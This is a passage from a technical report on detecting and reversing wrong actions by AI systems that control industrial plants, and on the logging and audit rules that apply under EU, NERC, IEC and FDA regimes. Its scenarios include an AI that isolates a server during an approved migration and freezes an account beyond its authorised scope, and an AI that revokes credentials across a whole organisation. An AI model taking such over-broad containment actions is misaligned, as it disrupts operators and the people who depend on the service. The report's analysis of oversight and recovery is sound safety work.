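- Is the old value safe in the plant's present condition? A setpoint that suited the morning may leave too little water for the evening peak.
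- Does another change depend on the one being reversed? If so, the software has to reverse the later change first or leave both in place.

If a check fails, a person should choose a new value. In effect, the person is then choosing a compensating action.

Even the right value may need to be restored gradually. If an AI has lowered a furnace's temperature setpoint from 850 °C to 790 °C, restoring it in one step can make the controller open the fuel valve wide and heat the metal unevenly. Raising the setpoint by 2 °C a minute takes half an hour, during which the operator watches the temperature and can stop the increase if the furnace doesn't respond as expected.

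### Handing control back without a jump

Fallback can cause a disturbance of its own if the conventional controller starts from a different output. Many such controllers calculate their output as

output = K × error + I.

The error is the setpoint minus the measured value, K is a fixed number, and I is a term that builds up from past errors. Suppose the AI is running the tank's variable-speed pump at 70% of full speed. The setpoint is 4.0 metres, the level is 3.6 metres and K is 20 percentage points per metre, so K times the error is 8 percentage points. If I is still 50 from the last time the controller ran, the pump drops to 58% as soon as the controller takes over, which can send a pressure surge down the pipe.

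To prevent the jump, the controller tracks the AI's output while on standby. At the handover, it sets I to 70 − 8 = 62, so its first output is 70%, and it adjusts the speed from there. Engineers call this bumpless transfer.

A smooth handover from the AI to the PLC keeps a wrong output in place for a while. If the AI had been running a chlorine pump at three times the right speed, the PLC would start at that speed, so a sudden change to a fixed safe speed is better. Falling back to the PLC also doesn't help if a stuck level sensor caused the AI's error and the PLC relies on the same sensor. The plant then needs another measurement, or a person to check the tank.

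Software that defends or supports a process can need a handover too. Finner and colleagues restart software from a clean copy to remove faults and malicious code. They note that this has little effect on users when the software keeps no record of its past activity and other copies share the work. Their vehicle navigation program keeps such a record, so they first switch the user to a simpler alternate version and then restart the main one. The alternate cannot be restarted while the user depends on it.

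### Reloading controller logic

Restoring overwritten logic takes more care than restoring a setpoint because the logic determines how the controller responds to every later reading. In *Don't Just Detect, Restore*, Hoffman stresses that restoring a workstation differs from restoring a PLC or a safety instrumented system. Engineers also have to validate the control logic, alarm limits and interlocks (rules that block dangerous combinations of actions), and restore connected systems in the right order. Hoffman teaches for the SANS Institute, which sells training in such recoveries, but the technical point doesn't depend on that.

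For the tank, a reload could go like this:

1. Bring the process to an agreed safe state. Somebody runs the pump by hand and reads the gauge on the tank wall.
2. Disconnect the AI and the workstation that wrote the bad logic, so that neither can write it again.
3. Take the last approved program from storage that the AI can't reach. Check its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone has altered the file.
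4. Check that the program fits the PLC's present hardware and firmware.
5. Load the program, read it back and compare it with the approved copy.
6. Check the settings that may not be part of the program, such as the sensor's range.
7. Test the start, stop and alarm levels with the pump disconnected.
8. Let an authorised engineer return the PLC to automatic control, and watch at least one full cycle.

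The sixth step can prevent an overflow. Suppose the backup dates from March, and in June a technician replaced the six-metre level sensor with one that covers eight metres. Both sensors send 4 to 20 milliamperes. The restored program is identical to the version engineers approved, but it still treats 20 milliamperes as six metres, so it underestimates the level by a quarter. It is supposed to stop the pump at 4.5 metres, but when it calculates that level, the water is actually at six metres, the rim of the tank.

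CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to define a known good state, or thresholds for safe behaviour, so they can tell when to restore from a backup. For the tank, the known good state would have to include the sensor's range as well as the program.

### Noticing a wrong action

Reversal prevents the harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to reverse < time until the harm occurs.

Suppose the AI wrongly stops the pump when the tank is at four metres, and the utility wants to keep at least one metre in reserve. The level falls 30 centimetres an hour, so there are ten hours to restart the pump before the tank reaches that reserve. If the first warning is a low-level alarm at two metres, almost seven of those hours will have passed before anyone learns of the mistake.

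A prediction attached to the action can reveal the mistake much sooner. The AI stopped the pump because it judged that the level sensor had stuck, so the reading should stay the same. If the reading falls by ten centimetres in the next 20 minutes, as expected from the town's demand, the sensor is working and the pump should restart. Separate software should compare the reading with the prediction, because the AI that misjudged the sensor may also misjudge the evidence against its decision.

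Some mistakes leave less clear evidence. If the AI blocks a harmless computer, no attack follows, but none would follow a successful block either. The operator learns of the mistake only if someone checks the computer or its user complains. A survey of industrial security staff gives some idea of how often people notice problems themselves. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that dedicated OT detection tools found 38% of cyber incidents and human operators noticed 20%. The survey didn't cover AI mistakes, which may be easier or harder to notice.

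The operator on shift should be able to suspend the AI, remove a network block or restore a setpoint without asking permission. Restarting a furnace or reloading logic can do more harm than the original mistake, so those reversals need someone who knows the process. Hoffman finds that during an incident it is often unclear whether security staff, suppliers, engineers, operations or management are responsible for the decision to restore, and recommends deciding this in advance.

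Reversing an AI's action can be a mistake, for example when an intruder whose connection the AI has correctly blocked phones the control room, poses as a contractor and asks for access. The operator should call the contractor back on a known number before removing the block, and the record should show who reversed the action and why. The AI can propose reversals, but it shouldn't undo a person's correction of its mistake, or the two could keep reversing each other's changes.

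### An approved migration mistaken for ransomware

A successful rollback can leave a lot unresolved, as an invented incident in the SecODD framework shows. Kang and colleagues describe an AI that detects mass renaming of files on a critical application server, a typical sign of ransomware. The AI disconnects the server from the network, ends the users' sessions and freezes the account that the server's programs use. But the renaming was part of an approved data migration, and the isolation disrupts a service for customers.

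The audit first checks the AI's level of authority, which allowed it to take reversible actions alone. The action fails the next check because the authorised scope did not include the migration window. The stored evidence, the speed of human override and the rollback all pass. Most of the responsibility falls on the organisation that deployed the AI, which had not kept it informed of planned changes. The audit also finds gaps in the supplier's testing for drift and the infrastructure provider's delivery of logs. The passes are assumptions of the scenario, so they aren't evidence that a real rollback would have worked.

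The scenario also gives the AI more authority than the framework seems to allow. Kang and colleagues elsewhere give freezing such an account on a critical system as an example of a high-impact action, but here the AI does it as a reversible action. If each step had required the right authority, the AI could have disconnected the server but would have needed authorisation in advance to freeze the account.

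Under one proposal, the AI could only give advice when information about planned changes is missing, and it would need two independent signs of ransomware before starting containment. If it repeatedly made the same mistake on a class of critical equipment, it would lose its authority to act alone on that class.

Suppose the water utility moves its SCADA software to a new server on a Sunday morning. The AI detects files being renamed in bulk and isolates the old server. The PLC keeps controlling the pump because it doesn't need the server, but the operators' screen freezes at 3.8 metres and their alarms stop. An operator notices after 40 minutes. In that time the real level has risen by at most 13 centimetres with the pump running, or fallen by 20 with it off, so the tank is in no danger. In a chemical reactor, the same delay might be dangerous.

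Removing the block takes a minute, but reconnecting everything at once could cause a new problem. The operator may have pressed "start pump" several times while the screen was frozen, and the server may now send all those old commands. The half-finished migration may also have left two servers able to write setpoints. A safer reversal has this order:

1. Somebody reads the gauge at the tank and tells the control room the level.
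2. The engineer in charge of the migration confirms that the file changes are legitimate.
3. Staff delete the waiting commands and make sure that only one server can write to the PLC.
4. They reconnect the server for reading only and compare its display with the gauge.
5. They allow commands again, then decide whether to finish the migration or return to the old server.

The lost readings may be unrecoverable unless the PLC stored them. The AI could have avoided most of this trouble by first blocking only the server's connections to the office network for 15 minutes, leaving the traffic between the operators' screen and the PLC alone.

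In another scenario from Kang and colleagues, maintenance has left a clock wrong, so time-based login codes fail in large numbers. The AI mistakes this for an attack and revokes credentials across the whole organisation. Correcting the clock doesn't restore the credentials. Kang and colleagues would not let the AI take this action by default, and would use narrower actions instead, such as limiting the rate of login attempts. In a plant, such a lockout could also prevent the operators from reversing anything else, so they need emergency access that the AI can't revoke.

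### The Hatch shutdown of March 2008

False data has already caused an automatic shutdown without any AI. *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (Krebs, 2008) reports that on 7 March 2008 an engineer installed a software update on a single computer on the Hatch plant's business network, and Unit 2 went into a 48-hour emergency shutdown. The computer monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's main control systems, and the update was meant to synchronise the data on both.

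When the computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system. The safety systems treated the missing data as a drop in the water that cools the nuclear fuel. Garabito's *Software Update Shuts Down Nuclear Power Plant* quotes this explanation from an article by Krebs, which cites a report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Shutting down was a reasonable response to what looked like a loss of cooling water. But restoring the correct data could not return the reactor to power, because a tripped reactor has to go through a controlled restart. The mistake came from a computer that was only supposed to monitor, so a list of the AI's permitted commands wouldn't cover every way it can affect a plant. An operator also has to check what happens when the AI's computer restarts, sends blank values or disappears.

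A current of zero from the tank's level sensor means a broken wire, so the fault isn't mistaken for an empty tank. This distinction can be lost when the data passes through several computers and one of them replaces a missing value with zero.

### Measuring and rehearsing recovery

Recovery planners use three measures. The recovery time objective is the target time for completing a restoration. The recovery point objective is how far back the restored copy may date, which limits how many recent changes the plant can lose. The maximum tolerable downtime is the longest outage the plant can bear. For the tank, the maximum tolerable downtime is ten hours if the level starts at four metres and the utility wants to keep one metre. A recovery time objective of six hours would leave four hours for noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

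Kang and colleagues use rollback plans that list the conditions before and after, the access rights, the order of recovery and the checks. They measure recovery completion time, which runs from the start of the rollback until the system is back in a safe state. If a rehearsal fails or exceeds its time budget, the AI loses its authority for that class of action until a new test succeeds. Recovery completion time leaves out the delay before the rollback starts, so a ten-minute rollback looks excellent even if the operators took seven hours to notice the mistake. A utility should therefore also record the time from the wrong action to the safe state.

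Faster recovery lowers the cost of a false-positive action, F, and therefore the confidence the AI needs to act alone. Suppose a needless pump stop costs 20 for the restart and 10 for each hour the pump is off. If the operators take eight hours to notice and restart it, F is 100, as in the earlier threshold calculation. If the check on the falling level cuts this to two hours, F is 40. With review and delay costs unchanged, the threshold drops from 0.71 to 39 / 80, or about 0.49. The utility can use the lower threshold only if rehearsals show that the pump can be restarted within two hours. If nobody restarts it within about thirteen hours, a tank that began at four metres is empty and the cost rises steeply.

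SANS recommends quarterly tabletop incident exercises that include engineers. These can show who would make each decision, but not whether a backup loads. Hoffman advises rebuilding real systems, including control logic, screens, stored data, firmware and network settings. A full rebuild is nearly impossible during production, so plants can do it in maintenance periods or practise on spare equipment. Rebuilding reveals missing files and incompatible versions. For the tank, engineers could load faulty logic onto a spare PLC connected to a simulated tank and time how long a technician who hasn't seen the fault takes to reverse it. Even after ten successes in a row, the failure rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

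Many plants have backups but don't test recovery. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), a SANS survey of 330 industrial professionals, found that 66% had backup, recovery or failover procedures for OT, 52% had set recovery time and recovery point objectives, and only 33% tested or simulated recovery. Of the cyber incidents respondents reported, 19% took more than a month to remedy after containment. These incidents involved intruders and often damaged systems, so their recovery times are a poor guide to how long it takes to reverse one wrong setpoint. They are more relevant to cases where an AI has overwritten logic in many controllers.

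In the 2026 survey, 27% of respondents expected to restore their most critical facility within a day after an attack that required manual operation or a full rebuild. The figure was 46% among organisations that tested their plans at least once a year and had fully included control systems in their continuity planning. Both figures are self-assessments, as Zorz (2026) points out in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*. Testing may speed up recovery, but organisations that test may also have more staff and better equipment to begin with. According to Hinton, the data security company Cohesity found that real recoveries take about twice as long as planned.

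### How long people can run a plant by hand

If the AI fails but the PLC still works, the plant can fall back on the PLC. People have to run the process by hand only if the conventional control system is lost too, for example because the AI has overwritten its logic or isolated its servers. The 2026 survey asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could sustain safe production for more than 48 hours without central control. Only 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% did not know.

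A utility might manage manual operation for a weekend but not for a month. With steady demand of 60 cubic metres an hour, the water in the tank takes five hours to rise from 3.5 to 4.5 metres and a little over three to fall again, so somebody has to switch the pump about six times a day. Ten similar tanks would need nearly 60 visits a day, including at night, by people who also have to test the water and repair faults.

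According to Hinton, 31% of the ransomware attacks in the survey involved an outage of eight to 30 days. A plant that can run by hand for two days would then need another solution, such as reduced output, a spare controller or water from a neighbouring utility.

Senior security executives were much more confident. In a separate, smaller SANS survey, all of them expected production to continue if office IT were completely compromised, 62% by relying on manual controls for a time and 38% because isolated control systems would keep running indefinitely. The comparison isn't exact, because losing office IT is a milder problem than losing central control. SANS, which sells training, and the seven security vendors that sponsored the research also have an interest in finding plants unprepared. Even so, 40% of practitioners couldn't answer the question, and a plant could find the answer by running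 a drill.

In 2023, SANS reported that 56% of organisations had a documented plan, tested in exercises, for running their control systems at reduced capacity or by hand during a cyber incident. Such a plan may cover only part of the plant or only a few hours, so the 56% figure is consistent with the much lower one for full manual operation beyond 48 hours.

Running the plant by hand also depends on particular people. In the 2026 survey, 68% of respondents said losing one or two key employees would delay the response or put it at severe risk. Yet the executives reported that only 58% of incident exercises required plant managers and frontline operators to attend, while 83% required the office IT security team. As the AI takes over more routine work, the remaining operators get less practice. A utility can keep them in practice by having them run one tank by hand for a full shift every few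 months, with the AI switched off and the float switch still connected.

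## What regulators require to be recorded

The records an operator needs to reverse a wrong action overlap only partly with those that regulators require. Regulators wrote most of the rules on industrial records before AI could take autonomous actions. The EU's AI Act covers such actions, but as of December 2026 its logging duties do not yet apply. A grid operator who keeps only the required records may have a record of when a breaker opened but not of why the AI opened it.

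### Logs under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires logging only for "high-risk" AI systems and divides the duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer uses it. When a water utility buys its AI, the supplier is the provider and the utility is the deployer. A utility that builds its own AI has both sets of duties.

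The main rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 12*, is that a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must include events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, events the provider needs to monitor the system after sale, and events the deployer needs to monitor its operation. For some biometric systems, the article lists minimum contents, such as the start and end time of each use and the people who verified the results. It has no such list for water or electricity, so the provider has to judge whether a confidence score or a refused command is relevant.

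Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives this rule for providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* gives it for deployers. If the AI runs on the supplier's computers and the utility receives no copy of the logs, only the supplier has logs to keep, and Article 26 doesn't oblige the utility to obtain a copy.

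Deployers have other duties that depend on good records. They must monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think using it as instructed may present a risk. After a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Six months of logs provide little evidence about the error rate of an AI that is rarely wrong. At five actions a day, the logs cover about 910. Even if all were correct, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 1 in 300. Six months can also miss a whole season, so a utility whose AI performs poorly in storms has a good reason to keep its logs for years.

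### When infrastructure AI is high-risk

The Austrian regulator RTR lists the infrastructure covered as critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. AI used there is high-risk only if it is a "safety component". *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, from the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls this a narrow gateway because a system has to meet several conditions at once. Refineries and most factories are not on the list, but AI there can still be high-risk through product law, for example as a safety component of pressure equipment that needs an outside assessment.

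*Recital 55* of the Act describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect its physical integrity, or people's health and safety and property, but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. This description fits a separate water-pressure alarm better than an AI that runs the pump.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act's general definition. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure endangers them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

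Suppose a supplier sells an AI that saves electricity by choosing when a town's water tank fills. Its purpose is optimisation, but a mistake could make the tank overflow onto a neighbour's house. The exception for dangerous failures seems to make the AI a safety component. The supplier could reply that the tank's float switch would stop the pump first, and the amendment doesn't specify how likely the harm has to be.

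The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* offers draft examples:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| AI used as a pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | AI that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance |
| AI that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water | AI that forecasts energy demand |
| AI that monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights | AI that warns a grid control centre of a likely outage |
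| AI that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | AI that detects anomalies in grid data for a person to check |

The two examples in the last row are hard to tell apart, since a person who checks an anomaly may well use it to decide on a shutdown. None of the electricity examples involves an AI that opens a breaker itself. The Commission exempts the outage warning partly because that system doesn't act by itself, and it treats the AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk. These two classifications suggest that an AI that opens breakers would be high-risk if a mistake could endanger people.

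AI that defends a network is harder to classify. The Commission exempts cybersecurity monitoring of an electricity grid, but the system in its example only alerts staff and operates independently of the systems that control the grid. A defensive AI that isolates the operators' screen is not independent of those systems. Its supplier could argue that its purpose is solely cybersecurity, which *Recital 55* exempts, while a regulator could point to the danger of isolating the screen by mistake.

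The examples won't settle such disputes, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider may also conclude that its system is not high-risk, even though its use is listed, because it poses no significant risk. The provider must then register the system and document its assessment, which authorities can request.

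### Application dates after the amendment

The high-risk duties for infrastructure were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The amendment, which took effect on 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as electricity and water supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, also describes the Act as applying in part, with full effect in 2028.

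Under the amendment, the AI Act's logging duties will not apply directly to AI safety components in machinery such as factory robots. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements, including log retention, to the EU's machinery regulation by 2 August 2028. For other products, the Commission can limit the provider's logging duties where product law already gives equal protection.

AI systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The European Union applies this exemption to a type and model, not to each unit. If a supplier sells the first unit of a grid AI in November 2027, an identical unit that a utility buys in 2029 could also be exempt from the logging duties. The amendment doesn't specify whether retraining the AI counts as a significant design change, although suppliers may retrain it every month.

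Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design never changes. This could affect town-owned waterworks.

### Grid records in North America

NERC, the grid's standards body, has no standard specifically for AI logs. Its standards become mandatory in the United States when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, while Canadian provinces adopt them separately. The standards cover the bulk grid, mostly equipment at 100 kilovolts and above, and exclude most local distribution lines.

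CIP-007-6 is the main standard for security logs. NERC classifies the grid's computer systems as high, medium or low impact according to how much harm their loss could do. Owners of high- and medium-impact systems must log successful logins, failed login and access attempts, and detected malicious code, as far as the equipment can record them. They must keep these logs for at least 90 days for all high-impact systems and for medium-impact systems in control centres, but not for medium-impact systems in substations. Owners of high-impact systems must also review a summary or sample of the logs at least every 15 days.

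An AI that opens a breaker through an account that is already logged in may leave no new entry in the logs that CIP-007-6 requires. The standard doesn't require a record of the command, and a wrong command doesn't fall under its requirement to log detected malicious code.

CIP-010-4 covers change control. For high- and medium-impact systems, the owner must document a baseline of the operating system or firmware, installed software, open network ports and security patches. The owner must authorise and document each change to this baseline, check afterwards that security controls still work, and update the baseline within 30 days. For high-impact systems, the owner must also check for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days. The owner must keep evidence of compliance for three years.

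A new version of an AI program would change the baseline, but a new confidence threshold might not, because settings are not among the listed items. An engineer could therefore lower the threshold from 0.9 to 0.6 without triggering the standard's change record, even though this would affect the AI's behaviour far more than many software patches.

CIP-015-1, the internal network monitoring standard that FERC approved in June 2025, will require owners to collect network data and to detect and evaluate anomalous activity. It takes effect on 1 October 2028 for high- and medium-impact systems in control centres, and two years later for other medium-impact systems with outside connections. Owners must keep the data on an anomaly at least until they have dealt with it, and protect that data from unauthorised deletion or change. If an AI does the detecting and classes an attack as normal, the standard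 does not require the owner to keep the data that would reveal the mistake.

PRC-004-6 covers wrong operations by protective relays. When a relay system has opened a breaker on the bulk grid, the owner has 120 days to determine whether the system misoperated. If the cause is unknown, the owner must keep investigating, with at least one step every two full calendar quarters, until it finds the cause or formally declares that it can't. After finding the cause, it has 60 days to write a corrective action plan or explain why it won't make one. It must keep the evidence for at least 12 months after completing each step. Owners also report their relay operations and misoperations to NERC every quarter under a separate data request.

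Under PRC-002, owners of the substations that matter most during faults must also record when each breaker opens or closes, using clocks accurate to within two milliseconds of universal time. The data only has to remain retrievable for ten days, so engineers who start investigating an outage after two weeks may find that the recorder has overwritten the records they need.

### IEC 62443-3-3

Plants outside the electricity grid often rely on IEC 62443-3-3, a 2013 standard for the security of industrial control systems. The standard doesn't mention AI, and it binds a supplier or operator only if a contract or regulation requires it.

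The standard requires a control system to be able to record events including access control, request errors, operating system events, control system events, backups and restorations, configuration changes, signs that someone is probing the network, and changes to the log itself. Each entry needs a time, source, category, type, event identifier and result. The source can be a device, a human user's account or a software process, so the log can record an AI as the source of a configuration change.

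Other requirements depend on the security level, which runs from 1 (protection against accidental misuse) to 4 (protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources). From level 3, the system must be able to determine whether a particular person took an action. Only at level 4 must it also do this for software and devices. A plant at level 3 can therefore comply even if it can't prove that the AI, rather than another program using the same account, changed the water tank's setpoint.

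The system must alert staff when recording fails, without interrupting essential functions such as the PLC's control of the pump. The standard requires enough storage for the logs but sets no retention period.

### Medicines manufacturing

Drug manufacturers have had to keep detailed audit trails for longer than most other industries. Since 1997, 21 CFR Part 11 has governed electronic versions of records that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires. It calls for secure, computer-generated audit trails with a time stamp for each time an operator creates, changes or deletes a record. Changes must not hide earlier entries. In 2003 guidance, the FDA said it would use discretion in enforcing the audit trail requirements, although other regulations still require many of the underlying records.

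Part 11 doesn't mention AI. It refers to the entries and actions of operators, so it's somewhat unclear whether it covers an AI that changes a reactor's temperature setpoint by itself. A cautious manufacturer would log the change as it would a person's, under the AI's own user account.

The current version of Annex 11 to the EU's GMP guidelines has applied to computerised systems since 2011. Manufacturers should consider, based on the risk, having their systems record all GMP-relevant changes and deletions. They have to document the reason for each one and review the audit trails regularly. The 2011 text doesn't mention AI. A revised Annex 11 went out for consultation in July 2025 together with draft Annex 22, which contains proposed rules for AI.

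In the United States, manufacturers must generally keep batch records for one year after the batch expires, and the audit trail for at least as long as the record it belongs to. In the EU, they must keep batch records for one year after the batch expires or five years after it is certified, whichever is longer. For a batch certified in December 2026 that expires in December 2028, manufacturers must keep the records until December 2029 under the American rule and December 2031 under the European one.

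The FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter of 2 April, applies the agency's manufacturing rules to a company's use of AI. The company, a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, had used AI agents to write drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records. The FDA found that nobody had adequately reviewed these documents, which violates 21 CFR 211.22(c), the rule that makes a company's quality unit responsible for approving procedures and specifications.

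Inspectors also found that the company had distributed drugs without first validating its production process. The company replied that it had not known of this requirement because the AI agent's output had never included it. If the company resumes production, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any AI output used for manufacturing compliance.

The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026) that earlier FDA warning letters about AI dealt with whether an AI product was itself a medical device. The new letter is limited evidence of how the FDA would treat an AI that controls a process, because it concerns written documents, doesn't cite Part 11, and went to a company that also had insects in its building and did no microbiological tests of its finished products. It does show that a manufacturer can't excuse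 a violation by blaming the AI. A manufacturer that uses AI for such documents should therefore keep evidence of who reviewed each one and what they checked.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Whom it binds | What they must record | Minimum retention | Covers AI by name? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Events relevant to risk, modification and monitoring | Six months | Yes |
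| CIP-007-6 | Owners of high- and medium-impact grid systems | Logins, failed access, malicious code | 90 days, mainly in control centres | No |
| CIP-010-4 | Same owners | Changes to software, ports and patches | Three years for evidence of compliance | No |
| CIP-015-1 | Many of the same owners, from October 2028 | Anomalous network activity | Until they have dealt with it | No |
| PRC-004-6 | Owners of relays and breakers on the bulk grid | Misoperations, causes and corrections | 12 months after each step | No |
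| PRC-002 | Owners of selected substations | Breaker operations and electrical disturbances | Ten days | No |
| IEC 62443-3-3 | Nobody, unless a contract or law requires it | Access, configuration changes, system events | None | No |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Companies with electronic records under FDA rules | Operators' changes to records | As long as the record itself | No |
| EU GMP Annex 11 | Medicines manufacturers in the EU | Changes and deletions, with reasons | As for other GMP records | No |
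| Draft Annex 22 | The same manufacturers, if adopted | Test results, confidence scores | As for other GMP records | Yes |

Some of the most useful data is kept for the shortest time. An investigator who wants to compare a breaker's exact opening time with the AI's decision has ten days to obtain that record, while records of a software patch are kept for three years.

### What the rules leave open

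Most of these rules don't specify a file format. PRC-002 does, requiring owners to supply breaker times as comma-separated text and electrical waveforms in the standard COMTRADE format. At its higher security levels, IEC 62443-3-3 requires the system to export logs in an industry-standard format but doesn't name one. Two utilities can both comply with the AI Act and still need different programs to read their logs. ISO/IEC 24970, a separate standard on logging for AI systems, addresses this problem.

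Few of the rules require a recorded reason for an action. Annex 11 does, but it was written for people, who might write that they corrected a typing error. If an AI changes a setpoint and the log gives "model output" as the reason, the entry arguably satisfies the rule without explaining the change. Draft Annex 22 would require manufacturers to record which features of the data contributed to a model's decisions during testing, but not to do so for every decision in live use.

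Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the AI's role, but it excludes AI in critical infrastructure. For example, a family whose house floods because an AI kept a pump running would have no right to an explanation under that article.

None of the rules clearly requires a record when an AI evaluates an action but does not take it, so missed actions can go unrecorded. If the tank's AI gave a stuck sensor a score of 0.3, below its threshold for acting, Article 12 might cover that judgement as an event relevant to risk, but a provider could reasonably read the article as covering only actions.

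The rules also leave gaps in the record of approvals. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors are not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. Suppose an operator approves a pump stop after two seconds while handling 50 alarms. A log that records only "approved" and a name would not distinguish this from a careful review. Recording how long the operator had the request open and what evidence was on the screen would help an auditor tell them apart.

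CISA and ASD's ACSC warn in their joint guidance that operators may need an audit trail of AI decisions for regulatory compliance, and that producing one may be difficult. Operators can easily save the inputs, the score and the command, but explaining how the inputs led to the score is difficult because a learned model may combine hundreds of readings in a way that no engineer can state as a rule. If operators also save a copy of the exact model, engineers can at least rerun the decision and change one reading at a time to see its effect.

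### A wrongly opened breaker in Europe and America

Suppose an AI in a utility's control centre is allowed to open breakers to divert power away from overloaded lines. A faulty current sensor makes it 97% confident that a line is overloaded. It opens a breaker on another high-voltage line, and 30,000 customers lose power for 50 minutes.

The AI Act's logging duties would not apply to a mistake at a European utility in December 2026. If the same mistake happened on 1 March 2028, they would apply if the AI was a safety component and its model had either reached the market after 1 December 2027 or changed significantly since then. The AI is probably a safety component, because it is meant to prevent damage to the grid and its failure can cut off people who depend on electricity. The supplier would have had to build in logging, and the utility would have had to keep the logs under its control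 until at least 1 September 2028.

The logs required by Article 12 should contain enough information to identify the risk. There is a strong case for logging the faulty reading, the confidence score, the threshold and the model version, since engineers can't trace the mistake without them. But the article doesn't list any of these, so a supplier might log only the command and the time.

The utility would also have to decide whether this was a serious incident. The Act's definition includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. A 50-minute outage is reversible, so it probably wouldn't count by itself. If a patient at home died because a ventilator lost power, the utility would have to inform the supplier and the authorities.

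The standards in force for American utilities already require several records, but these cover the equipment and accounts more than the AI's decision. At substations covered by PRC-002, a recorder shows to within a few milliseconds when a breaker opened. The control centre's logs show when the AI's account last logged in. If the AI logged in five months before the breaker opened and stayed connected, the utility may already have deleted that entry, because it only has to keep the logs for 90 days.

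PRC-004-6 would probably not require an investigation, because it applies to protection systems. NERC defines a protection system as relays that respond to electrical quantities, together with the sensors, communications, power supply and circuits they need. An AI that sends commands from a control centre doesn't fit that definition well. It might instead count as a remedial action scheme, NERC's term for automation that detects predetermined grid conditions and corrects them. Under PRC-012-2, owners have 120 days to analyse each operation of such a scheme. It is debatable whether a learned model responds to "predetermined" conditions, so the utility should settle the classification with its regional reliability organisation before the AI goes live.

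The outage would also be too small for an emergency report on lost load. NERC's event-reporting standard, EOP-004-4, sets the threshold at 300 megawatts for at least 15 minutes for large utilities and 200 megawatts for others. If each of the 30,000 customers used two kilowatts, the loss would be 60 megawatts.

The duties change if the AI makes the same mistake by changing a relay setting. Suppose it lowers the current at which a relay trips, and the relay opens the breaker the next day under a normal load. The relay system has now misoperated because of a wrong setting, so PRC-004-6 applies. The utility has to identify the misoperation, find the cause and write a corrective action plan or explain why it won't. It has up to 120 days to identify the misoperation, but it could delete the login records from the day of the change about a month before that deadline.

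## Log formats, timestamps and tamper evidence

Most plants already keep four kinds of record, each for a different purpose. Suppose the water tank's AI expects a hot evening and raises the setpoint from 4.0 to 4.3 metres at two in the afternoon. The four records might then contain these entries:

| Record | Purpose | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Security event log | Detect intruders | 9 July, 08:12: account "tank-ai" logged in |
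| Process history | Analyse the process | 14 July, 14:00: setpoint 4.30 m, level 3.70 m |
| Alarm and event sequence | Show what happened, in order | 14 July, 14:00:04: pump started |
| Configuration history | Track software and settings | 1 July: model version 4.2 installed |

An investigator who has all four records can establish that the setpoint changed while the AI's account was logged in, and that the pump then started. The records don't show whether the AI or another program on the same account made the change, what the AI had predicted, how confident it was, or whether the safety layer had refused a larger change. They also omit the times when the AI considered raising the setpoint and didn't. The readings may also be incomplete if the historian drops small changes.

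### What the existing formats can carry

Syslog, defined in the internet standard RFC 5424, is a common format for security logs. Each message has a header with the time, the machine and the program, followed by optional named fields and free text. Suppliers can put a confidence score in a named field, but they may each name it differently. Receivers must accept messages of up to 480 bytes and should accept up to 2,048, so a full record of an AI decision often won't fit. The AI's software can instead send a short summary with an identifier that points to the full record.

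OPC UA, a protocol that controllers and industrial software use to exchange data, defines an audit event for a changed value, with fields for the time, the user, the old value and the new one. The program that makes the change can attach its own identifier, which lets an investigator match the event to the AI's record. Some OPC UA servers don't generate audit events, however, and the standard event has no field for the AI's confidence or the evidence behind the change.

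Power grids have their own formats. In an IEC 61850 log, a relay or other substation device stores values with their time, quality and a "reason for inclusion", which records only why the device made the entry, for example because a value changed. A COMTRADE file holds the electrical waveforms around a disturbance, so it can show the current in a line just before a breaker opened. IEC 62351-14 covers cybersecurity events in power systems, such as failed logins, and is meant to make equipment from different manufacturers report them the same way.

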